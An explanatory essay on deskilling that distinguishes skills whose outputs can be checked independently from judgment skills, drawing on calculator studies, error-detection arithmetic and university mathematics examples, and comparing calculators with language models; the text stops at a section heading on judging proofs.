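# Fungible Skills and Judgment Skills: When Losing an Ability Costs Nothing and When It Removes the Power to Check

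## Two kinds of skill and how their outputs are checked

Deskilling is the decline of a skill through disuse, usually after a machine takes over the work that kept the skill in practice. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, trace the concern to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes away the ordinary work that keeps operators able to deal with a fault. AI systems that write code, read scans and draft legal briefs have since extended the concern to many more occupations.

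Many skills disappear without leaving anyone worse off. Few people can still extract a square root by hand, but a calculator can do it, and anyone can check the answer by squaring it. Diagnosing an unclear illness seems different, because a doctor who can no longer reach the diagnosis may also be unable to tell when a machine's diagnosis is wrong.

People can replace a *fungible skill* with another source of the same output and lose nothing, because they can check the output without having the skill. Lawyers and economists call grain and banknotes fungible because any unit can replace another. A *judgment skill* is one whose output, so the argument goes, only someone who could have produced it can assess. The two differ in whether there is an *independent check*, a way to tell whether an output is right without using the skill that produced it. Without a check that works, users end up with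 *undetected errors*, which are wrong outputs they accept as right.

These labels are not standard, and other writers have made similar distinctions under different names. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, an essay on university mathematics, separates "bounded" checks, which confirm an answer with little effort and without reconstructing it, from "unbounded" checks, which do not. Ravindran, in *Is AI Creating Incompetent Experts?*, sorts tasks into verifiable and judgment-based, then asks whether the person using the AI is an expert. A novice with a judgment-based task is in what Ravindran calls the danger zone, where convincing nonsense goes unnoticed. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, asks only whether checking takes less effort than solving.

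Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, divides work differently, into execution, which produces a first output, and evaluation, which judges whether the output is correct. Gan scored 19,265 task descriptions from a US government database of occupations by how much execution each contains. But Gan acknowledges that some evaluation is mechanical, so this division doesn't match the one between fungible and judgment skills. Osano's version comes closest because it is based on how the output is checked. The same skill can be fungible for one output and a judgment skill for another, depending on what checks are available.

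### A cheap check, and where it stops

A person asked to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 can, with no better method, divide 8,633 by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first 23 primes leave a remainder, and the 24th, 89, goes in exactly 97 times. Someone with more skill may notice that 8,633 is 93² − 4² and get the factors 93 − 4 and 93 + 4 in a few seconds.

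A user who has no idea how to find the factors of 8,633 can still use school multiplication to check that they are 89 and 97. 89 × 100 is 8,900, and subtracting 89 × 3, which is 267, leaves 8,633. The check is the same whether the factors came from a mathematician, a program or a lucky guess. The gap in difficulty between finding factors and checking them widens as the numbers grow. Cryptography relies on similar gaps, such as those in one-way functions, which Language Log's *The paradox of hard and easy* defines as easy to compute on every input but hard to invert for a random one.

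Now suppose the tool's answer is that 8,633 is prime, meaning it has no such factors. The user has nothing to multiply, and using only multiplication and division, they would have to test the claim by searching for a factor, which is the job they wanted to hand over. If somebody produced a single factor, the user could refute the answer at once.

A list can fail in a similar way. There are 28 ways to write 8,640 as a product of two whole numbers, ignoring order. If a tool lists only 27 of them, every line passes the multiplication test, but the list is still wrong because of an *error of omission*. Ravindran gives the same warning about tasks that a novice can fact-check, where the facts may all be right while something important is missing. A user can notice an omission, but only by knowing what a complete answer would contain. For example, a user who knows how to count divisors would expect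 28 lines and see that one is missing.

### The kinds of check

The multiplication puts the answer back into the problem. Yang's examples include running a program to see whether it works and clicking on a web address to see whether the page exists. Such checks are quick, but they test only the condition that the user puts in, so a page can pass the check and still not support the sentence that cites it.

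When an answer can't be checked by putting it back into the problem, a second, independent source may help. If two calculators each err on 5 percent of sums, and their errors are unrelated, both err on one sum in 400 on average. Even then, someone comparing them would be fooled only if both gave the same wrong figure. If both contain the same faulty chip, their agreement doesn't show that the answer is right. Gan and Gan give a less obvious case, in which a human reviewer and a second AI model both rely on the same incorrect reference material. An answer key is also a second source, and some problems look easy to check only because someone has one. Kim argues in *rethinking verifiability* that, for competition mathematics problems with short numerical answers, checking a solution without the key is almost as hard as finding the solution.

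Later events can also show whether a decision was right. This *outcome feedback* requires no expertise when the outcome is plain, as when a bridge falls down. But it arrives too late to change the decision, and chance makes it less reliable, since a patient may recover despite the wrong treatment. Economists use the term *credence goods* for purchases whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them, such as some repairs and medical treatments.

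A track record shows how reliable a source is, but not whether a particular output is correct. Someone who knows that a tool has been right 990 times in 1,000 has good reason to accept its next answer, but cannot tell from the record whether that answer is wrong. To establish the record, somebody had to check those 1,000 outputs by another method. The record also goes out of date. Gan and Gan describe automated checkers that lose accuracy with no visible sign, for instance because the work now differs from the cases on which people validated them.

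The remaining check is inspection by a skilled person, who reads the proof or goes through the accounts and judges whether they are sound. It is the only one of these checks that uses the skill itself. The inspector and the user can be different people, as they are for most of what people buy. But someone must still have the skill, and a user who cannot judge the work has to decide whether the inspector is reliable.

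### Counting the errors that nobody notices

Suppose a tool errs at rate *e* and the user catches a share *d* of its errors. Undetected errors then occur at rate *e*(1 − *d*). If losing a skill lowers *d*, that rate rises by *e* times the drop in *d*, and the added harm is this increase times the harm each undetected error does. Losing the skill therefore does little harm if the tool rarely errs, if the user still catches nearly the same share of errors, or if each undetected error does little harm.

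The catch rate *d* may not depend on the skill at all, as when a user checks the factors of 8,633 by multiplying them. Errors may also hardly matter, as when a program recommends a film. Or the error rate *e* may be tiny. If a tool errs once in 100,000 outputs and a user's catch rate falls by 50 percentage points, the user lets through one extra error in 200,000 outputs.

A very small *e* protects the user only while the tool is available. Gan and Gan simulated organizations whose staff work alongside an automated checker and which decide how much practice to pay for. While the checker is running, an organization with the weakest version catches 86.8 percent of errors, and one with the strongest version catches 99.3 percent. The organization with the strongest checker stops paying for routine practice, and when the checker first fails, its staff catch 21.5 percent of errors, compared with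 75.0 percent for staff who had the weakest checker. The gap shrinks to 6 percentage points after ten periods because retraining starts at once. These results depend on assumptions about how fast people forget and relearn, so they show how a better tool could leave staff less able to catch errors without it, but they are little evidence of how often that happens.

An invented example shows what the user sees in the meantime. A tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, so *e* is 5 percent. The user never rejects a correct output. At first the user catches 80 percent of the errors, but some years later, out of practice, the user catches 30 percent.

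| | User catches 80% | User catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 15 |
| Undetected errors | 10 | 35 |
| Tool's error rate as the user sees it | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 1.0% | 3.6% |

The tool is equally accurate in both columns. But caught errors fall from 40 per thousand to 15, so a user who judges the tool by them will conclude that it has improved, even though missed errors have risen from 10 to 35. The user's records contain nothing that would reveal this mistake, and the user might well respond to the apparent improvement by checking less.

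A better tool could make up for the lost skill, but the improvement would have to be large. With a catch rate of 30 percent, the tool's error rate must fall from 5 percent to about 1.4 percent to keep undetected errors at 10 per thousand. A fall to 2 percent would leave 14 undetected errors per thousand.

Finding out *d* takes a deliberate test. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors among outputs that are otherwise verified, then counting how many the user finds. The result holds only for the sorts of error that somebody thought to plant. The test must also count false alarms, meaning correct outputs that the user rejects, since a user who rejects everything catches every error. Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that Gan and Gan use, combines the two rates into one index of sensitivity:

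z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs rejected)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. One of the simulated organizations catches 50.0 percent of errors without its checker while rejecting 5 percent of correct outputs. If it were willing to reject 20 percent, it would catch 78.9 percent. The index is 1.645 in both cases. The staff have become more suspicious and no more skilled.

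Asking people how well they check is a poor substitute for testing them. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave study, reports that participants' confidence in verifying difficult problems fell from 85.7 to 68.1 percent, and treats the fall as a sign of eroding skill. But participants could equally have become less confident because they had learned how many errors they used to miss.

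The formula also leaves out what happens after the user catches an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes this step in a fuller model of the same kind, in which a worker who spots an AI's error redoes the task by hand. In the paper's illustrative settings, the AI gets 65 percent of tasks right and the worker 75 percent. Suppose the worker catches 80 percent of the AI's errors. Out of 100 tasks, the AI gets 65 right, the worker catches 28 of the 35 failures, and 21 of those come right the second time, for a total of 86. A worker who could still spot the errors but could no longer do the task would be left with 65 correct outputs and 28 known failures. Even with an independent check, someone or something still has to supply another answer when the first is wrong.

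### Checkable outputs that nobody checks

*d* depends on both whether a user can check an output and whether the user does. It is roughly the share of outputs the user checks multiplied by the share of errors a check catches. Someone who checks one factorization in ten by multiplying the factors will catch about one wrong answer in ten, however reliable that check is.

Varone, Bolici and Crowston (2026), in *From Learning-by-Doing to Doing-Without-Learning*, use "verification intent" to name what is missing when people can check an output but don't. They interviewed 16 university faculty and students who use AI tools to write research software. Nearly all said, without being asked, that checking is important. But one opens the code only when the results fail a "sniff test", and another cared little about understanding code that cleaned survey data. These are early results from a small group,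 but they suggest the problem is choice more than ability, since these people can read code and decide when to do so.

Choosing not to check can be reasonable. In the model of Huang and colleagues, checking takes effort and its benefit is proportional to the AI's error rate, so a worker who weighs the two checks an accurate tool less. The worker may reasonably check nothing, even when the institution that bears the consequences of mistakes would want more checking. *Automation bias* is a different failing, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other available evidence, including one's own judgment. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes two forms of it in medicine: a clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared, or drops a correct judgment because the system's advice was wrong. In both cases the clinician may have the skill to check.

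### Losing a skill and never having it

Deskilling is losing a skill, while *never-skilling* is failing to acquire one because a tool did the work from the start. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Questions on AI in education* (2026) lists both as concerns in medical training, along with "mis-skilling", or learning the wrong lessons from a flawed tool. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* (2025), a literature review, uses a term similar to never-skilling, "upskilling inhibition", for reduced opportunities to acquire skills.

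Researchers need different evidence for deskilling and never-skilling. To show deskilling, they can test the same people before and after the tool arrives. Never-skilled people have no earlier skill to measure, so researchers have to compare them with people who learned without the tool. The users also have different evidence about the tool. In the invented example, the deskilled user once caught 40 errors per thousand and might remember it. A never-skilled colleague has caught 15 per thousand since the first day, so has no reason to doubt that the tool errs 1.5 percent of the time.

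An organization may be slow to notice never-skilling because its senior staff trained under the old arrangements. Gan's model assumes that people learn to evaluate work by doing it, and predicts that the supply of evaluators will fall only when the affected generation would have become senior. Nobody has yet tested that prediction.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

The case for protecting judgment skills rests on a claim about what assessment requires, which has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that only someone who could have produced an output can assess it. Osano comes close to this, writing that an unbounded check takes "essentially the competence needed to have done the work", and often more, because avoiding a plausible mistake is easier than spotting one. Elsewhere in the essay, Osano says only that the ability to verify "can approach" the competence to construct.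 The weak version is that assessment draws on some of the same knowledge as production. For example, a tenant may know what a good lease has to cover without being able to draft one.

The strong claim implies that *d* falls to the level of guessing once a person can no longer do the work, unless some independent check remains, while the weak claim implies that it falls only part of the way. If the strong claim is right, training must keep the people who check the work good enough to do it. If only the weak claim holds, a shorter course in what goes wrong and where to look might be enough. Huang and colleagues assume the strong claim is false, since their model gives each worker separate parameters for detecting errors and for efficiency at the task, and lets the two vary freely.

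Some failures that seem to support the strong claim fit the weak one just as well. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay on whether people can safely delegate research to AI, attributes hidden defects in delegated work to buyers not knowing what to pay attention to, and compares them to the defects in most of the goods in the writer's house. But a buyer can learn to test a chair's joints without becoming a joiner. The buyer lacked knowledge of where chairs fail, which is a fairly small part of the joiner's skill.

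*The more the merrier?* explains that psychologists who study groups call a problem highly *demonstrable* if members who failed to solve it are still likely to recognize a correct solution when someone else proposes it. On such problems, one solver is enough to convince the group, an effect known as "truth wins". When demonstrability is low, members who could not find the answer may not recognize it either. The strong claim is, in effect, that judgment skills apply to problems of low demonstrability.

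However, recognizing a right answer in a group is easier than catching a wrong one alone. In a group, the person who solved the problem can argue for the answer, and *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* notes that the strength of that argument predicts whether the majority changes its mind better than the solver's confidence does. Someone using a tool may get a fluent argument for the wrong answer and hear nobody argue against it. A fair test of the strong claim would therefore give people who cannot do the work a mixture of right and wrong outputs, with nobody to point out the faults.

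## Arithmetic and the pocket calculator

Pocket calculators reached American classrooms in the 1970s and took seconds to do the long multiplication and division that pupils spent years learning. Some teachers feared that children would stop learning arithmetic. *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 1975 report of the worry that pupils might be unable to "count if their calculator batteries ever go dead". Reformers answered that calculators would free lesson time for problem solving. *Calculators in the Classroom* (MCATA, 1977), a collection from Alberta's mathematics teachers, includes a piece titled "Computational Skill is Passé".

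The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), the main US professional body in the field, sided with the reformers. It endorsed calculators in 1974, when a basic model cost nearly $50, and in 1980 it asked schools to use them at all grade levels. Teachers were slower to adopt them. *Using Calculators in Pre College Education* (1981), an annual review, notes that there was still resistance in schools. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*, cites a 1982 finding that fewer than 20 percent of elementary teachers let pupils use calculators in mathematics lessons.

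Written calculation should be a strong candidate for a fungible skill, because a sum has one right answer, which a second method or a second calculator can confirm. But pupils who stop calculating might also lose the feel for numbers they need to recognize an absurd answer, and then they could not check the calculator themselves.

### Pupils tested without their calculators

Researchers ran more than a hundred studies comparing pupils who used calculators with pupils who covered the same material without them. To combine the results, they calculated effect sizes by dividing the gap between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. An effect size of 0.30, for instance, would put the average pupil in the calculator group at about the 62nd percentile of the other group.

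Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, combined 529 effects from 79 reports, and published the calculator findings with Donald Dessart in 1986. The results relevant to lost skill come from paper-and-pencil tests taken without calculators. On these tests, average pupils who had used calculators in lessons did better than those who had not, in both basic skills and problem solving. In Grade 4, however, sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills. Calculators made no difference for the weakest and strongest pupils.

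Ellington updated this work with 307 effects from 53 studies that appeared between 1984 and June 2000. On computation tests without calculators, low-ability pupils who had used calculators in lessons scored higher, with an effect of 0.30. The effect in mixed-ability classes was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. High-ability pupils who had used calculators did worse, by about 0.31, but the results of those studies varied too much for the average to mean much. Problem solving improved slightly across all groups, by 0.12. The Grade 4 damage did not clearly reappear, since the effect on basic skills in mixed-ability classes up to Grade 5 was 0.07, also too small to distinguish from zero.

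One result went the other way. Pupils who had used graphing calculators, which plot functions as well as do sums, scored 0.27 lower on computation by hand. The difference was statistically significant, but Ellington calculated that two more studies finding no effect would have made it insignificant.

The pupils in these studies generally did not lose the ability to do sums on paper. But most of the tests measured what they had just learned, while the fear in the 1970s was that skills would fade over years. Ellington found only four effects on whether pupils retained their skills when tested without a calculator. The average effect was −0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.11. The average calculator pupil could therefore have ended up anywhere from about the 35th to the 55th percentile of the other group, so the data are consistent with either no loss or a fairly serious one.

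Ellington found too few results to analyze whether pupils carried their skills over to other areas of mathematics, and none of the 53 studies reported data on estimation. Hembree's earlier result on estimation was positive but not statistically significant. The largest syntheses therefore contain almost no evidence about estimation, the skill people would need to check a calculator. Voinea and colleagues summarize this literature as showing no general erosion of skills across grades or ability levels. Their summary is fair for tests of recent learning, but it doesn't mention the Grade 4 result or the lack of data on retention.

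### Better scores and weaker skills

*Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps* (Loveless, 2004) raised two doubts about the studies. One is that fewer than 20 percent of those in Ellington's synthesis involved pupils in Grade 4 or below, the grades in which schools teach basic arithmetic. Calculators could do the most harm in these grades, because a child who has not yet learned to multiply has no skill to maintain. Yet in 1989 the NCTM recommended calculators from kindergarten to Grade 4. Ellington was more cautious, advising that pupils up to Grade 2 use calculators only for experimentation and recreation.

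Loveless also has doubts about the tests. The average effect was 0.43 in the 13 studies that let pupils use calculators on a computation test and 0.03 in the 15 that did not. Pupils who score well with a calculator may only have become better at using one.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American pupils, gave nine-year-olds ten whole-number problems with and without calculators available. In 1999 they got 85.3 percent right with a calculator and 57.2 percent without. For multiplication alone, the figures were 87.9 and 42.5 percent. Between 1990 and 1999, scores with calculators rose by 2.4 percentage points while scores without them fell by 1.9. An official who saw only the calculator scores would conclude that children were getting better at arithmetic.

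This is weak evidence that calculators caused the decline. Schools also put less emphasis on computation in the 1990s, and nine-year-olds' unaided scores in 1999 were still higher than in 1982. But a test that allows the tool can hide a decline in the unaided skill, whatever caused it.

### Learning the facts first

Whether a calculator hinders learning seems to depend on what the pupil already knows. Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* describes a 2008 experiment by the psychologist Bethany Rittle-Johnson and her student Alexander Kmicikewycz, in which third graders spent a class period practicing multiplication. Some worked out the answers themselves, while others read them from a calculator. All then used a calculator to check.

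On a later test, pupils who had known few multiplication facts did worse if they had practiced with the calculator. For pupils who already knew some, how they practiced made no difference. Rittle-Johnson concluded that children should first learn to calculate answers on their own, after which calculators are fine even for basic multiplication facts. One class period can't show what years of calculator use would do, but the result may explain the damage Hembree found in Grade 4, when many pupils are still learning written arithmetic.

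The calculator group got through more problems and made fewer errors, although some of its members were learning less. A teacher watching the lesson might therefore have overestimated how much they learned.

Learners may not notice when they learn less with a calculator. In *Why Do The Math?*, Pyke, LeFevre and Isaacs (2008) had 32 undergraduates practice an unfamiliar arithmetic with letters, in which A + 4 = E because E is four letters after A. Each student practiced one set of six problems with a calculator and another set without one, repeating each problem 36 times. On tests without the calculator, the students got 86.4 percent of the problems right in the calculator set and 90.5 percent in the other. But when practice ended, they believed they had memorized 65 percent of the calculator set and only 55 percent of the other.

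The evidence for that illusion is mixed. After each practice answer, the students also said whether they knew it from memory. By the end, they said they did slightly less often with the calculator (64 percent) than without it (71 percent), the opposite of what the illusion would predict. The harm from calculator practice was also limited. The students had missed a chance to memorize some facts, but they could still work out an answer. On new problems, which they had to solve by counting through the alphabet, the type of practice made no difference to accuracy.

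### A calculator that gave wrong answers

These studies measured whether people could calculate without a calculator. *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) tested whether people notice when a calculator is wrong. The researchers programmed an on-screen calculator to display false answers and ran three studies with 482 undergraduates, who thought they were helping to test a tutoring program.

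Study 1 had 240 students, half of whom received the false calculator. It gave correct answers to four of six problems but added 15 percent to the answers for the third and fifth. For 1994 − 1942 it showed 60 instead of 52, and for 6,766 ÷ 12 it showed 648 instead of 563.83. Some students saw only the numbers, while others saw the same problems in words, as a grandmother's age in 1994 or the price of a credit hour at their university.

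Someone could have caught either error without redoing the calculation. The first answer has to end in 2, because 4 − 2 is 2. The second must be below 600, because 600 × 12 is 7,200, which is more than 6,766.

LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious if they retyped the calculation (which gave the same false answer) or entered the correct answer after seeing the false one. Of the students who used the calculator, 20 of 94 showed suspicion on the subtraction and 8 of 109 on the division. In a feedback box at the end, only 4 of the 120 students with the false calculator mentioned doubting it. Making some students wait four seconds for each answer, which might have given them time to estimate, did not help.

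For Study 2, the researchers recruited 120 students at another university and raised the error to 120 percent, so the calculator showed a woman born in 1942 as 114 years old in 1994. They also added two errors that break basic rules of arithmetic. The calculator gave −9 × −7 the wrong sign, and it showed 0.5 × 0.9 as 3.45, although half of 0.9 can't be more than 0.9. In Study 3, they repeated this with 122 students and offered a $5 gift card to each of twelve students from the top 15 percent of performers.

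| Problem | Study 1: 15% too high | Study 2: 120% too high | Study 3: 120% too high, with prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7, wrong sign | not used | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9, shown as 3.45 | not used | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

For each problem, the table shows the percentage of students using the calculator who showed suspicion. The percentages are calculated from the counts because two of the percentages printed for Study 3 do not match their counts. If anything, the figures overstate how many errors students caught, since a student who retyped the sum, saw the same wrong answer and accepted it still counts as suspicious.

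Most students accepted the division answers even when these were more than twice the correct size. The size of the error mattered less than the table suggests. LaCour and colleagues compared the studies and found that the larger error did not significantly raise suspicion among students who saw bare sums. The increase came from those who saw the problems in words. A student who knows how long people live can, without subtracting anything, reject an answer that gives a grandmother's age as 114. This independent check works only when the user knows something about the subject of the sum.

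More numerate students were also more likely to be suspicious of the false sizes. On a 28-question test of topics such as fractions, probability and estimation, each extra point raised the odds of suspicion by 13 to 27 percent, depending on the study. These students were no less likely to use the calculator, so they did not avoid the errors by working in their heads. This fits the weak claim, that checking an answer takes some of the knowledge needed to produce it. However, numerate students may also have been more careful in general, and the studies can't separate the effects of numeracy and carefulness.

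The prize did not make students more suspicious. Students in Study 3 did better on the numeracy questions, averaging 16.6 points compared with 14.4 in the first two studies, and LaCour and colleagues take this as a sign that the prize made students try harder. But a chance at $5 is a fairly weak incentive, and people might check more carefully when a mistake would cost them a lot of money.

### Why poor checking did little harm

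A catch rate of 7 or 21 percent would be alarming with an unreliable tool, but a working calculator almost never gives a wrong answer. During practice in Pyke and colleagues' experiment, students were right 99.4 percent of the time with the calculator and 92.6 percent without it. To do as well unaided, they would have had to catch and correct about 92 percent of their own mistakes. Someone who uses a calculator and checks nothing still ends up with fewer wrong answers than someone who works without one.

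This is why long multiplication turned out to be replaceable. People can check a product independently, such as by dividing it by one of the numbers, but few seem to do so. The calculator's reliability protected users far more than their own checking did.

That protection covers only the calculation. In Study 1, LaCour and colleagues gave the other 120 students a working calculator, and 16 of them still got the division problem wrong. None of the 120 entered it a second time. The paper doesn't explain the errors, but the word-problem version allows a mistake that no calculator could prevent. It gives a tuition bill of $6,766 for four classes of three credit hours each and asks for the price of a credit hour. A student who divides by 4 instead of 12 gets $1,691.50, the price of a class.

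A problem in Studies 2 and 3 tested this more directly. Students had to find the value of −5.25², which by convention means squaring 5.25 and then making the result negative. Only 7 of 120 students got it right in Study 2 and 9 of 122 in Study 3. Most multiplied 5.25 by itself correctly but gave a positive answer. The calculator's output was correct, and repeating the calculation on a second calculator would only have confirmed it.

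Calculator users still need to choose the right operation and know roughly how large the answer should be. Neither requires long division, but estimating that 6,766 ÷ 12 is below 600 requires knowing that 6 × 12 is 72. Some of Rittle-Johnson's third graders failed to learn facts of this kind from a calculator. It seems reasonable to treat the long written procedures as fungible and to keep teaching the basic facts, because checking an answer depends on them. This is an inference, since no study in Ellington's synthesis measured estimation.

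It is also unclear whether calculators made people worse at checking. LaCour and colleagues cite a study showing that students almost never estimate an answer before calculating it, but it dates from 1982, early in the spread of calculators, so the habit of estimating may never have been common. Calculators are now so widespread that a controlled experiment on their long-term effect is close to impossible. The researchers suggest giving the false calculator to adults of different ages, which could at least show whether older people, many of whom learned arithmetic without calculators, are more suspicious of its answers.

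### The comparison with language models

People often cite the calculator as a reason not to worry about language models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that schools adapted to calculators by changing what they tested, and has described language models as a more extreme version of the same thing. Voinea and colleagues accept part of the comparison, agreeing that both tools take over some of the user's thinking and that their effect on learning depends heavily on how teachers use them. Calculators helped most when teachers designed lessons around them, and when pupils could also use them on the test.

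Voinea and colleagues describe four meta-analyses of research on language models in schools, with generally positive results. Most of the experiments, however, were brief, often lasting only weeks, and had no follow-up tests. Like Ellington's synthesis, they provide little evidence about what students retain.

The comparison between calculators and language models fails because a language model can do more of the task. Voinea and colleagues divide a task into three stages: framing the problem, transforming the inputs, and interpreting the result. A calculator only transforms the inputs. When friends split a bill, it can add and divide, but someone has to decide which numbers to enter and why division is the right operation. A language model can do all three stages, so the user can delegate the choice of operation as well as the arithmetic.

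Suppose four friends owe $120, including $36 for wine that one of them did not drink. If they use a calculator, somebody has to notice the wine. The food costs $84, or $21 each, and the three drinkers each add $12, so the drinkers pay $33 each and the fourth person pays $21. A language model given only the receipt and the number of diners might answer $30 each. The division is correct and the shares add up to $120, so the obvious check does not reveal that the answer ignores who drank the wine. The person most likely to catch the omission is someone who has already thought about how to divide the bill.

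Voinea and colleagues also point to the form of the output. A language model produces fluent text that seems complete, while a calculator gives a bare number that the user still has to interpret. This difference is probably real, but the false-calculator studies suggest that it protects people less than one might expect. Most of the students accepted the number they were given, even though interpreting it was left to them.

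The remaining difference is reliability. A calculator follows fixed, heavily tested rules, so correct inputs give correct results. A language model generates text by sampling from probabilities and can give a false answer to a well-formed question. Making it give the same answer every time would not solve this, since the false calculator repeated its error whenever a student retyped the sum. Calculators are trustworthy because people can test them against the known rules of arithmetic, but many questions people ask language models have no such rules.

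Users may well be warier of a language model than of a calculator, which has rarely given them reason to doubt it. But if they caught the model's mistakes only as often as the students in Study 1 did, they would miss between 79 and 93 percent of them, and would be safe only if the model made very few.

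## University mathematics: checking an answer and judging a model or a proof

A mathematics student may have to solve an equation and then decide whether it is a good model of the fish population in a lake. Anyone who can substitute the solution back into the equation can check it. But substitution can't show whether the equation suits the lake, and two good lecturers might disagree about that. Language models attempt both tasks and also write the kinds of proofs required in later courses.

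Osano, of the University of Cape Town, argues that examiners never cared much about the answers themselves. They gave marks for correct working because it was evidence of understanding that was easy to obtain, and it stops being evidence once an AI can produce it. Universities therefore have to decide which parts of that understanding students still need when an AI does the working.

### Checking an eigenvector

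An eigenvector of a matrix A is a nonzero vector v that A only rescales, so Av = λv for some number λ, called the eigenvalue. Osano uses the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which turns a vector (x, y) into (2x + y, x + 2y).

To find its eigenvectors, a student sets the determinant of A − λI to zero, where I is the identity matrix. This gives (2 − λ)² − 1 = 0, so λ is 1 or 3, and the student then solves a pair of linear equations for each value. A student who has never learned the method could ask an AI, which might answer that (1, 1) is an eigenvector with λ = 3. Putting x = 1 and y = 1 into the formula gives (3, 3), which is 3 times (1, 1), so the answer is right. If the AI had paired λ = 3 with (1, −1), the formula would have given (1, −1), and the student would know the answer was wrong because that vector's eigenvalue is 1.

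Osano says in one passage that a student who could not have produced an eigenvector can still confirm it, but says in the worked example that such a student cannot run the check. The first statement is correct, because the check takes a few multiplications and additions and the student needs to know only what Av = λv means.

The check can still miss errors. The vector (1, 1) passes even if the AI has left out the other eigenvalue. A student who knows that the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which is 4 here, could notice the omission. The vector (0, 0) also satisfies the equation for every λ, so a student who has forgotten that an eigenvector must be nonzero would accept a useless answer.

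### Choosing between two growth curves

Osano contrasts this with the choice between exponential and logistic growth. In exponential growth, a population P increases at the rate rP, so it keeps growing by the same proportion. In logistic growth, the rate is rP(1 − P/K), which falls to zero as the population approaches K, the largest number its environment can support. A student can confirm that the AI solved each equation correctly by substituting the solution back into it, but both solutions pass this check whichever law the population follows.

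Suppose a population starts at 100, with r at 0.5 per year and K at 10,000.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 272 | 267 |
| 4 | 739 | 695 |
| 8 | 5,460 | 3,555 |
| 12 | 40,343 | 8,030 |

After two years the curves differ by less than 2 percent, which an ordinary wildlife survey would probably miss. By year 12 one is five times the other. Waiting would show which equation fits, but anyone planning for the population has to choose in year 2, and that requires knowing what limits its growth, such as food or space. Solving the equations is a fungible skill, but choosing between them takes judgment, and a biologist who has forgotten how to solve either may choose better than a mathematician who can solve both.

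A correct calculation can also hide a bad choice, as Osano shows with a fishery. If people catch a fixed number H each year, a logistic fish stock P changes at the rate rP(1 − P/K) − H. Natural growth peaks at rK/4, when the stock is K/2. With the values above, an AI might answer that the lake can sustain a catch of 1,250 fish a year. The arithmetic is right, since a stock of 5,000 grows by 1,250 a year and fishing removes the same number.

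But if a bad winter cuts the stock to 4,900, its natural growth falls slightly below the catch of 1,250 a year, and the stock shrinks until no fish are left. The stock also collapses if the lake can really support only 9,000 fish, because growth then never exceeds 1,125 a year. With a catch of 1,000, the stock would survive that mistake and settle at 6,000, as long as it began above 3,000.

Osano seems to go too far in claiming that only a student who has done this analysis unaided can see how close the single figure is to a catch that would collapse the population. A student who could not do the analysis could ask the AI to repeat the calculation with K at 9,000, and would see the largest sustainable catch fall below 1,250. The student would need to know that K is an uncertain estimate and worth varying, but that is probably easier to teach than the rest of what a modeler knows.

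### Osano's two rules

Osano identifies a weakness, the *verification instability*, in the common proposal that AI should generate mathematics and people should verify it. Open-ended checks require a good deal of mathematics, which people have traditionally learned by doing the work that the proposal gives to AI. The more of this work students hand over, the less able they may be to verify the result. They risk never acquiring the skill (never-skilling), whereas Bainbridge worried about operators losing skills they already had (deskilling). Osano does not apply the argument to quick checks, such as the one for eigenvectors.

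Osano draws two rules from it. Under *Construct before you delegate*, students build the knowledge they need to understand and check a type of work before they routinely give it to an AI. Under *Let verification set the ceiling*, they delegate only what they can verify, so the limit depends on both the student and the task. The same student might delegate computing eigenvectors but not choosing a sustainable catch.

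Taken literally, the rules conflict when a student can check an eigenvector but cannot find one. The verification rule would let that student delegate the task, while the construction rule seems to forbid it. Osano softens this conflict by saying that students need not master every component by hand. But Osano also requires more for verification than substituting the answer back, since students must be able to interpret the result and relate it to the problem.

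Osano would move early practice into class time, on paper and for little or no credit, so that students gain nothing by using AI. Students would have to show that they can find the faults in wrong AI answers before delegating a type of work to AI.

The rule about construction assumes that students have to construct mathematics before they can judge it. Osano accepts that nobody has proved this, and universities may simply have always taught mathematics that way. Research on learning does not settle the question. Osano describes a dispute between cognitive load theory, which holds that novices learn best from guided instruction and worked examples, and experiments by Manu Kapur, in which groups that struggled without guidance produced worse solutions but learned more. Both sides agree that students must do some of the thinking themselves, but under cognitive load theory, explaining someone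 else's solution can count as that thinking.

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) take a firmer position in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, arguing that people learn to prove theorems by attempting, failing and revising, and that reading finished proofs is no substitute. Even if they are right about writing proofs, a student might learn to judge proofs without learning to write them. An experiment could compare how well students judge proofs after learning to write them and after spending the same time learning to find faults in them.

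### Students judging proofs

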